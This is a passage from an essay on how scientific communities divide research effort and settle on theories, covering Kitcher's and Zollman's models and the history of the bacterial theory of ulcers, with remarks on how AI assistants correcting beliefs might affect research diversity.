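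But the answer depends on how much harm a mistake does. Kitcher sets the loss from uniting behind a false theory equal to the gain from uniting behind a true one, and notes that such values are easy to change. If the loss is more than 4.6 times the gain, division is better even at 95%. The loss may well be that large when health agencies give the wrong advice in a pandemic, but it probably isn't for a team testing string theory. The assumption that false theories never overcome their problems favors division in every case, since, as Kitcher admits, clever people can keep a false theory looking plausible for a long time.

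### Believing one theory and working on the other

Laudan's earlier distinction between believing a theory and pursuing it seems to offer an easy solution to Kitcher's puzzle. All the chemists could believe the theory with 0.51 while some worked on the one with 0.49. They would all be rational, and the community would still have its variety, since discoveries depend on what people work on, not on what they believe. If so, individual and collective rationality never conflicted.

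Kitcher replies that this solution requires one principle of rationality for belief and another for pursuit, and that the second needs a justification. People should believe the better-supported theory because they want true beliefs. That aim also seems to give them a reason to work on it, since working out the consequences of a theory that is probably false will probably produce more falsehoods. Pursuing the weaker theory seems rational only when a researcher thinks of herself as one of many. She may then accept a role that serves the community's search for truth even if it sets back her own. Kitcher calls people who would do this altruistically rational, and doubts that there are enough of them. He also refuses to remove this conflict by defining rational people as those who choose whatever is best for the community.

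This reply is right about motives but claims too much. Suppose a chemist works alone for 20 years, and let *n* in Kitcher's formula be the number of years she spends on a method. By the same arithmetic, she should spend 11 years on method I and 9 on method II. She turns to the weaker method because more years on the stronger one would add almost nothing, so altruism plays no part. Pursuit therefore does have its own standard, the difference that more work would make, and this standard can favor the less probable option even for someone working alone. A community adds the temptation to leave the less promising work to somebody else.

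The distinction matters a good deal for AI correction. Kitcher's prize seekers all agree about the odds. The seven chemists on method II know it is the weaker method and use it because it is less crowded. An assistant that told all 20 the correct odds and left them to choose their own work would do no harm, and it might improve the split if some had misjudged the odds.

Suppose instead that people work only on what they believe in, and that the seven chose method II because they overrate it. A perfectly accurate correction sends them to method I, and the community's chance of success falls from 0.79 to 0.50. *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* (Viola, 2015) quotes the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who thinks that disagreement about the odds might be enough to keep research diverse. Where he is right, an assistant can make research less diverse just by correcting people's estimates,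 without advising anyone on what to work on. Viola adds the worse possibility that scientists all agree on a mistaken estimate and neglect the better method. Greed or loyalty might then lead some of them to that method when better reasoning from the same estimate would not.

Whether corrections of belief are harmless therefore depends on why dissenters do their work, which differs between fields and people, and on what the correction contains. In Kitcher's fable, an assistant that names only the better-supported theory would have recommended phlogiston to everyone at 11:59 and oxygen to everyone soon after noon. One that gave the odds, and added that hardly anyone was testing the alternative, would have given some chemists a reason to keep working on it.

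Keeping people on a rejected theory by leaving them misinformed has its own drawback. Wu and O'Connor (2021), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, attribute the benefit to diversity of practice, meaning that scientists run different tests and explore different options. They warn that the mechanisms that produce this diversity can also keep a community from agreeing promptly on a theory that works. A chemist who uses method II to win a prize will drop it when the evidence turns against it, but one who believes in the method may keep using it.

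### Credit for being first

Real scientists seldom share a prize equally. The priority rule gives all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, even if a rival was only a week behind. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, Strevens (2003) explains this apparent unfairness as a way of allocating researchers among programs. The rule suits science especially well because a second discovery of the same thing adds little benefit to society. Strevens compares it with a scheme that rewards scientists according to how much they raise their own project's chance of success. In his models, the priority rule draws more people to the project with the better prospects than this scheme does, while still leaving some on its rival, and comes closer to the best split.

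The priority rule can do this only if scientists expect credit to go to whoever earned it. Rubin and Schneider (2021), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, point out that most scientific credit is given informally, as colleagues hear of a discovery, attach a name to it and pass it on, so well-connected people tend to get the credit. In one of their simulations, an established group and a group of later arrivals make the same discoveries at the same time. The established scientists get the credit in 42.3% of cases and the later arrivals in 16.7%, with the rest tied, although the two groups are equally able. In another simulation, 100 scientists start out divided 70 to 30 between two programs, which is the best split for that model. The community quickly drifts away from that split as new scientists choose programs partly by where people like themselves have been getting credit.

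Journals may also make things harder for small programs. Heesen and Romeijn (2019), in *Epistemic Diversity and Editor Decisions*, prove under minimal assumptions that even impartial editing disadvantages less prominent programs, for purely statistical reasons. Strevens (2013), in *Herding and the quest for credit*, later examined how the priority rule can fail, considering several possible causes of herding, in which one program ends up with far more researchers than it can use.

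### What researchers would have to know

A prize seeker in Kitcher's model knows each method's chance of success for any number of workers and how many people are using each. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, doubted that real scientists know either, and simulated what happens when they don't. They placed 500 artificial scientists on a grid in which distance stands for lack of communication, and let them choose between an easier and a harder project. Each scientist earned credit for the difference they made. When everyone could see everyone else, at a range of about 24 units, the simulation reproduced the earlier results. At a range of 12 or less, most scientists chose the easier project, and below 7 nobody worked on the harder one. Scientists who can see only a few colleagues think the easier project is short of people, so they all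 join it.

Mistakes about the projects themselves did less damage. When the scientists' estimates of difficulty varied around the true values, between 1% and 7% of the scientists ended up on the wrong project, rising to nearly 12% when the projects differed more. The errors led too many scientists to choose the easier project when there were 500 scientists, and the harder one when there were 50.

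Muldoon and Weisberg also question what the probabilities mean. Phlogiston chemists had no chance of discovering how combustion works, because their basic assumption was wrong. A figure of 0.3 for their chance of success can only describe how someone would bet, and different people bet differently. Kitcher partly anticipated this objection, since he regards exact probabilities as an idealization of scientists' rough sense that too many or too few people are working on something.

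In the worked example, researchers would need only a rough sense of how many colleagues were on each method. A split of 17 to 3 is far from the best, yet it still gives the community a 0.73 chance of success. The large loss comes when nobody works on the second method, which is the error that poor information about colleagues produced in the simulations. An AI assistant could help prevent this error if it could tell researchers how many people were pursuing each approach. Weisberg (2010) explains in *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor* that modelers tried other frameworks because this one required scientists to know so much. One of these was his own, in which scientists explore a landscape they cannot see as a whole.

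### When rivals do not compete for the same prize

The chemists in Kitcher's story disagree about methods but agree about what they are looking for, and would all recognize the answer. De Langhe and Greiff (2010), in *Standards and the distribution of cognitive labour*, object that scientific rivals often have different standards for which problems matter and what counts as a solution. Learning a standard takes years, and a popular one offers more colleagues, journals and results to build on. A standard therefore becomes more attractive as more researchers adopt it, whereas a crowded method deters prize seekers.

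In their simulation, 1,000 scientists choose each period among five schools of thought. A school's appeal to a scientist is the scientist's fixed liking for it, between 0 and 1, plus *c* times the school's share of all published output. If *c* is zero, scientists follow their own tastes and the schools stay about the same size. If *c* is 1 or more, all the scientists eventually join one school, because even its least enthusiastic member gains more from its size than from leaving. Chance differences at the start determine which school this is. If *c* is below 1, a dominant school can lose its dominance as old members retire and new scientists arrive.

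In the model, stubbornness delays complete agreement but does not prevent it. A community of 500 scientists took about 390 periods to agree when its members grew more attached to a school the longer they worked in it, compared with 66 when they did not. The model does not label any school true or false, so it cannot show how often the wrong one wins. But it shows that Kitcher's reassuring result about self-interest depends on everyone wanting the same prize.

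Every model so far starts with the rivals already in place. Kitcher's monarch has an easier task because someone has already thought of both ways to find the structure of the molecule. *A Unified Model of the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2014) objects that new theories have to come from the same labor that develops the old ones, so a community that puts everyone to work on existing theories will never have another. In its simulation, a contribution to a theory is worth more when many colleagues currently work on it, and less when earlier contributions have used up the interesting problems. Scientists gather around a theory, exhaust it, and then find it worthwhile to invent another.

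## Simulations of how communities settle on a theory

Kitcher's chemists know from the start how promising each method is, but real researchers have to learn this from their own and each other's results. Their conclusions then determine what they study next, so a community can give up a good theory early and never produce the results that would have supported it. This is premature convergence, agreement on an inferior theory before anyone has properly tested its rivals. Since the 1990s, economists and philosophers have built models to find out when it happens.

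### Passing on verdicts and passing on evidence

People can lose most of their evidence when they share only their conclusions, even if the evidence takes no effort to gather. In the earlier marble game, suppose two-thirds of the marbles are one color and players put their three back after looking. Each red marble then doubles the odds that the bag is mostly red, and each blue one halves them.

The first player draws two red and one blue, and says "red". The next four each draw one red and two blue. Having heard only "red", each correctly works out that red is still the better bet and says "red" too. A listener who reasons perfectly from the five announcements will put the odds at about 10 to 1 in favor of red. Even three blue marbles would divide those odds by only 8, so the sixth player will say "red" whatever she draws, and so will everyone after her. But the first five players have drawn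 six red marbles and nine blue ones, which favor blue by 8 to 1. If the players had announced their marbles, the group would have switched to blue with the third player.

Zollman notes that a group will eventually escape such a cascade and reach the right answer if there is some chance that a player will see evidence strong enough to outweigh any number of announcements. In a science, a decisive experiment could provide such evidence, but many fields have to rely on individually weak observations.

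An assistant that tells a user only that a view is mistaken gives them a conclusion without the evidence. If it also says which studies tested the view and how large they were, the user gets some of that evidence.

### The bandit model

Researchers also have to produce their evidence, which creates a second way to lose a good theory. The usual model is the bandit problem, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), in which someone repeatedly chooses between options whose success rates they can learn only by trying them.

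*The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman 2007) begins with four medical researchers and a new treatment. Everyone already knows how well the old treatment works, so further work on it gives no evidence about which is better. Researchers A, B, C and D put the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66, and each works on the treatment they favor, so only C and D test the new one. It is in fact better, but each of them gets a mildly discouraging result, of a kind that has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse.

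Each of these results multiplies the odds by 0.4/0.6, or 2/3, and the two together multiply them by 4/9. When all four researchers have shared their results, D's odds are

0.66/0.34 × 4/9 ≈ 0.86,

a probability of 0.46. The other three fall to 0.18, 0.30 and 0.32. Nobody now thinks the new treatment is better, so nobody tries it, and no further result can change their minds. They have lost the better treatment for good. The chance of two such results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, and nobody has reasoned badly.

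If D had not heard about C's result, her confidence would have fallen to about 0.56 after her own result, and she would have carried on. Her next result would have been encouraging with probability 0.6, and an encouraging result would have returned her confidence to 0.66. Sharing results gave the researchers better-informed opinions, but it also stopped the only work that could have corrected those opinions.

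The general model comes from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal, who published it in 1998. In Zollman's version it runs as follows.

1. The old treatment works half the time. The new one works 50.1% or 49.9% of the time, and the researchers do not know which.
2. Each researcher starts with a random degree of confidence, between 0 and 1, that the new treatment is better.
3. In each round, each researcher gives 1,000 patients whichever treatment she thinks is better.
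4. She updates her confidence by Bayes's rule, using her own results and those of her neighbors in the network.
5. The simulation stops when everyone uses the old treatment, or when everyone is more than 99.99% sure of the new one.

If the new treatment cures *s* of 1,000 patients, the result multiplies the odds in its favor by

(0.501/0.499)^(2*s* − 1000).

With 485 cures, the factor is 0.89, which is enough to lower someone's confidence in the new treatment from 0.51 to 0.48, so they stop using it. Even when the new treatment is better, about one batch in six has 485 cures or fewer.

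### Rings, wheels and royal families

Zollman compared the ring and the complete graph with a wheel, a ring with one more researcher at the center who exchanges results with all the others. He simulated each network 10,000 times at each of several sizes, and the new treatment was always the better one. At every size, communities arranged in a ring found the better treatment most often, followed by those in a wheel and then those in a complete graph. Communities in a complete graph were by far the fastest, followed by those in a wheel and then those in a ring.

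Bala and Goyal had already found something similar in an infinitely long line of researchers. Under mild assumptions about what people believe at the start, the line is certain to settle on the better option, because it is practically impossible for everyone to get misleading results. They then added a "royal family", a few people whose results everyone can see. The line was then no longer certain to settle on the better option, because a run of bad luck in the royal family can turn everyone against it at once.

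The complete graph does worst of all even though it has no center, so the harm may come from the number of links rather than from having someone at the center. To separate the two explanations, Zollman tested every possible network of three to six researchers. The best predictor of failure was density, the share of possible links that exist. Adding clustering, the extent to which a researcher's neighbors are also neighbors of each other, improved the prediction somewhat. How unequally the links were distributed did not correlate with success. In this model, then, a hub does harm by adding links, so that more researchers see the same unlucky results.

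Dense networks react too strongly to disappointing results. Zollman compared the complete network of six people with the most reliable network of that size. After a disappointing round, about four times as many people changed treatment in the complete network. When only one person was still testing the new treatment, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have nobody testing it in the next round.

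All these results assume that the new treatment is better. When the old one is better, every network eventually settles on it, and sparse links only delay agreement. A community that does not know which treatment is better has to weigh the higher chance that sparse links give it of finding an improvement against the delay they are certain to cause.

The harm from added links also depends on what people share. Angere and Olsson reproduced the harm in Laputa, a different simulation framework in which people also form opinions of how reliable their sources are. They suspected that each added link exposes the group to more low-quality information. When they had people pass on only claims they judged highly certain, and never repeat a claim without new evidence for it, denser networks could do better than sparse ones.

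### Stubborn researchers

In 2010 Zollman published a more general version, prompted by the history of stomach ulcers, where one influential study had turned most researchers away from the theory that bacteria cause them. Researchers in this version are unsure about both treatments and consider every possible success rate. Their opinion of a treatment works like a record of *α* past successes and *β* past failures, which gives an expected success rate of *α*/(*α* + *β*). New results are simply added to the record. (The mathematical name for such an opinion is a beta distribution.)

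*α* and *β* start as random numbers between 0 and 4, so the researchers' initial opinions are based on almost no evidence. The true success rates are 0.5 and 0.499, each researcher treats 1,000 patients a round, and the simulation runs for 10,000 rounds. The ring again did best and the complete graph worst.

Zollman then made the researchers stubborn by letting *α* and *β* start much higher. A researcher whose record for a treatment begins with 3,600 successes and 3,400 failures expects a success rate of 0.514. A poor round with 480 successes in 1,000 trials lowers that estimate only to 0.510. The same round lowers the estimate of a researcher who starts with two successes and two failures from 0.5 to 0.48.

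When the starting numbers could be as high as 7,000, the order of the networks reversed, and the complete graph was clearly the best of the three. Its members had previously given up too soon, and stubbornness prevented that. The ring got worse because stubborn people who hear from only two neighbors do not collect enough evidence to change their minds, and many rings had still not agreed after 10,000 rounds. With an upper limit of about 3,000, the choice of network hardly mattered.

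These communities need transient diversity, a variety of views or practices that lasts long enough for researchers to test the rivals and then gives way to agreement. Either sparse links between researchers or stubbornness can provide it, but the two together make the variety last too long, and some researchers keep using the worse treatment.

Whether a stubborn dissenter helps therefore depends on how well the community shares its results. In this model, Popper's plea for some dogmatism makes sense if the dogmatists read and publish everything, but dogmatists who do neither make the community worse off.

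### How hard the problem has to be

Rosenstock, Bruner and O’Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, ran the same kind of simulation with a wider range of parameter values. They found that the ring's advantage shrinks quickly as the new treatment gets better, and then disappears, whereas Zollman had reported that the three networks ranked in the same order however much the treatments differed. The table gives their results for ten researchers who treat 1,000 patients each per round. The middle column, calculated with the formula above, shows how much a researcher learns from a batch with exactly the expected number of cures.

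| True success rate of the new treatment | Factor by which a typical batch multiplies the odds | Advantage of the ring over the complete graph |
|---|---|---|
| 0.501 | 1.008 | at its largest |
| 0.51 | 2.2 | under 2 percentage points |
| 0.525 | 149 | none |

At a true rate of 0.525, one ordinary round is enough for almost everyone to settle on a theory, and who talks to whom makes no difference. At 0.501, a typical round provides almost no evidence, so chance mostly determines what happens in the early rounds.

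Larger communities also need less protection against settling on the worse treatment. With 100 researchers and a true rate of 0.501, the complete graph settled on the better treatment in 99.12% of simulations and the ring in all of them. The complete graph took 20 rounds on average and the ring took 1,977, and few people would wait that much longer to remove an error rate of less than 1%.

The effect is strongest in the table where the two treatments differ by one patient in a thousand, so a community that settles on the wrong one loses very little. But Rosenstock and colleagues also found that the effect grows when researchers collect less data per round. A typical batch of ten patients at a true rate of 0.51 carries as much information as one of 1,000 at 0.501, and a difference of one patient in a hundred can matter a good deal. Premature convergence is therefore most worrying for questions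 where data arrive slowly, such as how to treat a rare disease.

Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the complete graph beat the ring in this model, but it can in others. In a model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, researchers occasionally try the option they think is worse. The ring does better when they do this 5% of the time, but the complete graph does better at 35%, because the exploration already keeps the community from giving up too soon. The difference between the networks also shrinks when the better option is easier to recognize. In another model, by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner, some participants are biased and try only to win the others over, and better-connected communities do better. Isolation protects people from misleading results but leaves them dependent on whichever few sources they have.

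Nobody knows which of these models best fits a given field, so Rosenstock and colleagues are less confident than earlier writers that real communities would benefit from communicating less. They add that it is odd to restrict the flow of data precisely where data are scarce. A community could instead keep some stubborn or exploratory members, or set a standard for how much data it needs before it drops a theory. They still accept that a community needs transient diversity, as it does in all the models they discuss. Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025), in *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, reach a similar view. They compare five influences on a community's accuracy: network density, community size, the strength of prior beliefs, adaptive ways of learning and weak ties. Reducing connections is only one way to improve accuracy, and the improvements often take a lot of resources.

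### Searching a landscape

A bandit problem has two or three options, all known in advance. Much research looks more like a search through a huge number of possible approaches, many of which nobody has thought of yet. A landscape model represents each approach as a location and its value as the height there. Researchers know the height where they are and where they have been, and perhaps the height where their colleagues are.

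Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, contrast such searches with the races for a single answer that Kitcher studied. Once somebody has found the structure of DNA, finding it again adds little. But in research on artificial DNA, three groups of chemists each contributed something different. One made the building blocks, another assembled them into a strand, and the third calculated the strand's properties. In Weisberg and Muldoon's model, each point on the landscape is an approach, which combines a research question, instruments, methods of analysis and background theories. The point's height represents the significance of the truths the approach would uncover.

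Weisberg and Muldoon sent three kinds of simulated scientist across this landscape. Loners ignore everyone else. They take a step, continue if the ground rises, and go back to try another direction if it falls. "Followers" prefer approaches that others have already tried, and "mavericks" avoid them. Communities of followers did worse than communities of loners, and communities of mavericks did far better than either. Adding mavericks to a community of followers made the followers more productive too, and since mavericks may take greater risks, Weisberg and Muldoon considered a mixture ideal in many fields. Johanna Thoma objected in 2015 that the success of all-maverick communities came from implausible modeling choices. Thoma built another landscape model in which, under certain conditions, a community does benefit from having both kinds of scientist.

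Weisberg and Muldoon kept their landscape simple. In the NK model, which comes from theoretical biology, the modeler can choose how rugged the landscape is. An approach consists of *N* choices with two options each, so with *N* = 20 there are just over a million approaches. *K* is the number of other choices that affect how well each choice works. If *K* is zero, a researcher can improve the choices one at a time and is sure to reach the best approach. As *K* rises, the landscape fills with local peaks, which are approaches that no single change can improve even though better ones exist elsewhere. Suppose an approach has three choices, 000 has a value of 0.6, 111 has a value of 0.9, and changing any one digit of 000 lowers its value to 0.5. A researcher who starts at 000 and makes one change at a time, keeping only improvements, will stay there.

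People can escape a local peak by copying a colleague on a higher one. In 2007, David Lazer and Allan Friedman used the NK model to study agents who periodically copy their best-performing neighbor and otherwise try small changes of their own. Agents in sparse networks improved more slowly but eventually found better approaches, because agents in dense networks all moved to the same promising peak before any of them had explored the others.

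Agents can avoid this without losing contact with each other. Suppose two communities of 100 agents have the same landscape, network and starting positions. In the first, agents copy the best approach they can see. In the second, they copy a randomly chosen neighbor who is doing better than they are. The first community leads early on, but the second usually ends up higher. The second also continues to do well as the network gets denser, while the first gets markedly worse. Agents in the second community never move to a worse approach, so all they give up in any round to maintain diversity is the faster progress they could have made by copying the best. The advantage is less reliable when agents copy in every round, because they have no time to explore around the approach they have just adopted.

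However, agents have an incentive to free-ride. In a community that mixes the two rules, agents who copy the best do better early on and also benefit from what the others discover later. But if everyone copies the best, the whole community does worse in the end.

### When success is hard to judge

In the landscape models described so far, researchers who look at a colleague's approach see its true value. Louis and Dubova (2026), in *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, drop this assumption. Their simulated scientists experiment in an artificial world that contains some real patterns and a lot of noise. Each scientist's theory is a small neural network fitted to the data. The scientists judge theories by how well they fit the data collected so far, while Louis and Dubova can also check them against the world itself. At intervals, scientists whose theories fit poorly copy parts of other scientists'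 theories. The simulations differ in, among other things, how strongly the scientists prefer to copy from theories that look successful.

In 2,301 simulations, scientists overrated their theories, and the gap between apparent and actual success widened considerably as the simulated world became more complex. The gap existed even when scientists didn't copy each other, but a strong preference for apparently successful theories made it larger.

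That preference improved the worst theories but made the best ones worse. Among the worst quarter of theories, the median error was 114 in communities that strongly preferred apparent success and 168 in communities without the preference. Among the best quarter, it was 88 with the preference and 68 without it, even though this comparison included communities with the preference only if they were good at recognizing quality. Average performance hardly changed. Scientists who worked on the same phenomena also made much more similar predictions when they preferred apparently successful theories.

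The result partly supports both sides of the argument about correcting people. Steering everyone toward the theory that looks best helps those whose theories are bad, which probably includes most people who reject an expert consensus. But it also gives the community fewer chances to find a theory better than any it already has. The model only represents people who build theories, so it doesn't cover someone who just wants to know whether to take a medicine.

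### When the evidence changes

A community that has settled on the right answer may still need to change it later because the world has changed. For example, a drug can stop working when bacteria become resistant to it or a virus mutates. *Learning, Diversity and Adaptation in Changing Environments* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Pattathil, 2023) models a population that chooses between two actions. At random moments, a coin toss decides which action is better until the next toss. People earn more for choosing the better action and for making the same choice as those close to them.

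The simulated communities have two kinds of link. Through strong links, like those between coworkers, people see everything their neighbors do and earn, and are encouraged to conform. Through weak links, like those between acquaintances, people occasionally learn what someone else is doing and how well it is going, without pressure to copy it.

If the world changes fast enough, a network made up only of strong links does little better in the long run than people who choose at random. Once all its members have settled on an action, nobody tries the other one, so nobody notices when it becomes the better choice. The action they keep using is right about half the time. Splitting the population into separate groups doesn't solve the problem, because some group will be using the other action and will notice the change, but the rest won't hear about it.

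Weak links between groups solve this problem. The best arrangement is a large, strongly linked core surrounded by enough small communities, each weakly linked to the core. The small communities do different things, and the core learns from them when to switch. This network resembles a star, but the center benefits because it gets information from communities that do not copy it.

In this model, the core needs only news of a change to switch. Hallgren and colleagues ask what people have to tell each other for a change of theory to spread. Their agents hold two theories of combustion at once. Phlogiston theory predicts that a burning solid loses mass, and oxygen theory predicts that it gains mass. Each agent tracks what each theory predicts and, separately, how strongly the evidence supports it.

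In a 600-round simulation, 24 agents observe a loss of mass for the first 80 rounds and come to favor phlogiston. The mass change then reverses. Four agents continue to see everything clearly, while the other twenty get only faint evidence of the reversal. If agents share how strongly they support each theory, the twenty soon come to favor oxygen too. If they don't share their support, the twenty do not become confident of oxygen before the simulation ends. Sharing only what each theory predicts slows their conversion compared with sharing nothing, although it makes their own predictions slightly more accurate. Agents who share both predictions and support change theory soonest.

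This seems to contradict the marble game, in which sharing verdicts was harmful. Part of the difference is that these agents report degrees of support, which carry more information than "red" or "blue". They also keep receiving evidence whichever theory they favor, and neither theory ever disappears, so they can't get stuck as Zollman's four researchers did. These differences make it unsurprising that conversion was quickest in a complete graph and in a wheel with a well-informed agent at the center, the two networks that did worst in Zollman's simulations. The four informed agents happened to be right, and the same sharing would presumably have spread a mistake just as efficiently.

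Hallgren and colleagues acknowledge that their agents do not choose experiments or invent theories, and that they have not tested whether keeping a theory that has fallen out of favor is beneficial. Their model adds a distinction that matters for anyone who reports on science, including an AI system, because people who learn only what a rejected theory predicts may never find out that the evidence has begun to favor it.

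### What diversity costs

Every way of keeping rival theories in use requires somebody to use the inferior option, and in medicine that means patients. Doctors may not ethically give patients a treatment they believe is worse just so that the profession can learn from it. This rules out the most direct form of exploration except where experts are uncertain which treatment is better.

The delay also creates opportunities for people who benefit from doubt. Tobacco companies only needed the safety of smoking to seem like an open question, and they paid for research that helped it seem so. Outsiders can't easily tell a community that is usefully exploring two theories from one that somebody is paying to stay undecided.

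Some of the mechanisms that help in simulations are bad in themselves. Communities can do better when members ignore evidence from another group, or when they have a mild tendency to dismiss whatever contradicts their beliefs, because both habits slow agreement. Stronger forms of these habits do harm. Zollman, citing Wu and O'Connor, warns that several of these mechanisms are especially likely to leave a community permanently divided, with each side trusting only its own evidence.

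Funding avoids most of these problems. A funder can pay a few laboratories to keep testing the less popular option while everybody shares all the results, so nobody has to be ignorant, stubborn or prejudiced. The funder must still judge which neglected options deserve the money, and researchers who take them on need compensation for the greater risk of finding nothing. But the sums may be small. In Zollman's example, all four researchers had seen both discouraging results, and D's confidence had fallen to 0.46. A grant for one more trial of the new treatment would have had a 60% chance of bringing her confidence back to 0.56, and she would then have continued her own research.

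## Historical cases of mistaken consensus and of harmful dissent

In 1967 a Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, asked his government for the kind of trial that might have saved the better treatment in Zollman's example. He believed that an infection causes peptic ulcers, sores in the lining of the stomach or the first part of the intestine. Most specialists blamed stomach acid, stress or both. A bacterium now called *Helicobacter pylori* does cause most ulcers. Philosophers of science often cite the long neglect of this theory as an example of a community giving up a good idea too soon.

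### Bacteria in the stomach

Researchers had seen bacteria in stomachs long before. *John Lykoudis, un pionnier oublié* (Berche, 2021) lists reports from human patients in 1875, 1906 and 1940, among others. In 1919, two Japanese veterinarians, Katsuya Kasai and Rokuzo Kobayashi, found spiral bacteria in cats with inflamed stomachs. They passed the bacteria on to mice, rabbits and guinea pigs, and protected rabbits with an arsenic drug that doctors used against syphilis. Berche thinks physicians missed this work because they and veterinarians took little notice of each other.

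*The Presence of Spirochetes in Human Gastric Mucosa* (Freedberg and Barron, 1940), a report from Boston, described spiral bacteria in the human stomach. In 1954 Eddy Palmer, a prominent American gastroenterologist, published a much larger study of stomach tissue from 1,180 people, about a fifth of them healthy. He found no such bacteria and concluded that earlier observers had seen contaminants from the mouth. But many of his subjects must have carried *H. pylori*, which was very common at the time.

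Palmer probably missed the bacteria because of his stain, the dye that makes parts of a specimen visible under a microscope. Šešelja and Straßer, in *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease*, point out that he used hematoxylin and eosin, which shows tissue structure very well, whereas the later discoverers used silver, which makes the bacteria stand out. Freedberg and Barron had already stressed the importance of silver in a paper that Palmer cited. But the stain may not be the whole explanation. Berche blames a delay in analyzing the samples, and Robin Warren, the pathologist who rediscovered the bacteria, first noticed them with an ordinary stain, as a thin blue line that his colleagues could not make out.

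Lykoudis knew nothing about stains. In 1958 he took antibiotics for his own bleeding ulcer, recovered, and began treating patients with a mixture of antibacterial drugs and vitamin A. He patented the mixture as Elgaco and eventually claimed to have treated 30,000 people. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected his paper in 1966. The next year he proposed that a state hospital give Elgaco to 50 ulcer patients and the usual treatment to another 50. He wrote that he could understand why the authorities would not approve his drug, but not why they would not test it. They refused the trial. In November 1968 a disciplinary committee of the Athens Medical Association fined him 4,000 drachmas. He died in 1980 without having convinced his profession.

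Science-Based Medicine's *H. pylori, Plausibility, and Greek Tragedy* considers this unfair but observes that only hindsight distinguishes Lykoudis from a quack. He never saw the bacterium, could not identify it, and relied on patients' testimony. About 30% of ulcers heal on a placebo, so about 9,000 of 30,000 patients would have been satisfied even if Elgaco did nothing. His notes do not record each patient's outcome, so nobody can say how well Elgaco worked.

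Doctors therefore had good reason not to believe him, but less reason to refuse the trial, which would have cost little and needed no microscope. Later antibiotics reduced ulcer recurrence by about 60 percentage points. If Elgaco had been half as effective, a trial with 50 patients on the drug and 50 controls would very probably have detected the benefit.

### How Warren and Marshall won

In June 1979, Warren, who worked in Perth, Australia, stained a puzzling biopsy with silver and saw large numbers of curved bacteria. Over the next two years he found them in about a third of the stomach biopsies he examined. In his Nobel lecture, *Helicobacter*, Warren (2005) recalls that clinicians told him everybody knew the stomach was sterile. They also asked why nobody had described the bacteria before, and took the apparent lack of earlier reports as evidence that there was nothing to describe.

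In 1981 Barry Marshall, a trainee who needed a research project, joined him. The next year they took biopsies from 100 consecutive patients and tried to grow the bacteria. Laboratory staff threw away the first 34 cultures after two days, when nothing had appeared. The next culture stayed in the incubator for five days over Easter, and colonies grew. Their paper, *Unidentified curved bacilli in the stomach of patients with gastritis* (1984), reports bacteria in 58 of the 100 patients, including all 13 with duodenal ulcers.

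Thagard (1997) reports in *Ulcers and Bacteria I* that the Australian Gastroenterology Society accepted 59 of 67 submissions for its 1983 meeting but rejected Marshall's. *The Lancet* wanted to publish the 1984 paper but could not find reviewers who believed it. The journal published it after Martin Skirrow, a specialist in similar bacteria, had the work repeated in his laboratory with similar results. Marshall also drank a culture of the bacteria, which inflamed his stomach but did not give him an ulcer.

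Treatment trials did the most to change minds. In one that began in 1985, ulcers returned within a year in 84% of patients who still had the bacterium and in 21% of those who no longer had it. In an Austrian trial published in 1993, ulcers returned in about 85% of patients who took only an acid-suppressing drug, and in very few who also took antibiotics. In 1994 an expert panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients infected with the bacterium.

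Much of the decade went into trials that needed a year or more of follow-up, although people often blame the delay on obstinacy. Thagard found that bacteriologists accepted the new species quickly. Gastroenterologists were slower, and they had more contrary evidence to account for, since acid-suppressing drugs healed over 90% of ulcers, though the ulcers could return once patients stopped taking them.

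The published literature changed more slowly than expert opinion. *Quantifying Evidence for Competing Biomedical Hypotheses using Large Language Models* (2026) describes a program that counts how often terms occur together in scientific abstracts. By that count, ulcers became more strongly associated with bacterial infection than with stress only in 2001, seven years after the panel's report. The researchers concluded that such counts are not enough to judge between hypotheses. An AI system that based its views on the volume of published text could defend a consensus that experts had already abandoned.

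### Did one study freeze the field?

In the usual account, researchers pursued the acid and bacterial theories side by side until Palmer's study ended research on the bacterial theory. Zollman used this account to motivate the model described earlier, suggesting that the outcome might have been better if fewer people had read Palmer. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, checked whether researchers were still pursuing the bacterial theory when Palmer's study appeared. They searched the medical database PubMed for English-language papers on the causes of peptic ulcer from 1943 to 1953, the years before his study, and analyzed 162 of them.

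Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those discussed the idea in detail. The word "acid" or a variant of it appeared in 145. A wider search found ten ulcer papers that mentioned bacteria at all in 1943–1953 and thirteen in 1954–1964. There is therefore no sign that mentions collapsed after Palmer, although the numbers are very small and most of the first ten papers had nothing to do with the theory.

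Radomski and colleagues suggest several other reasons for the decline. Early bacteriologists had blamed the wrong microbes, and others could not replicate their results. One of these bacteriologists, Edward Rosenow, thought infections in the teeth and tonsils spread to the stomach through the blood, and recommended surgery to remove them. The American surgeon Lester Dragstedt showed that acid alone could produce ulcers. From 1943 he treated ulcers by cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion, which appeared to work. Psychological theories were also popular, especially after ulcers became common among soldiers in the Second World War.

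The search covers only one language and one database, and citation records from the period are too sparse to show how many scientists relied on Palmer. Even so, the search shifts the burden of proof to anyone who says that his study stopped the research.

Researchers did neglect the bacterial theory, and Šešelja and Straßer argue that it still deserved work in the 1950s, because its supporters had answers to the main objections and open questions to study. But the case no longer supports the claim that researchers lost a good theory by communicating too much. Šešelja and Straßer draw the opposite lesson, since the advice about silver stain was in print and too few people acted on it. Frey and Šešelja, in *What is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models*, also warn against applying Zollman's results directly to real science. Radomski and colleagues doubt that historians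 will find a better example. When a misleading result circulates widely, more people can notice what is wrong with it, and the usual outcome is a controversy in which both theories keep some supporters.

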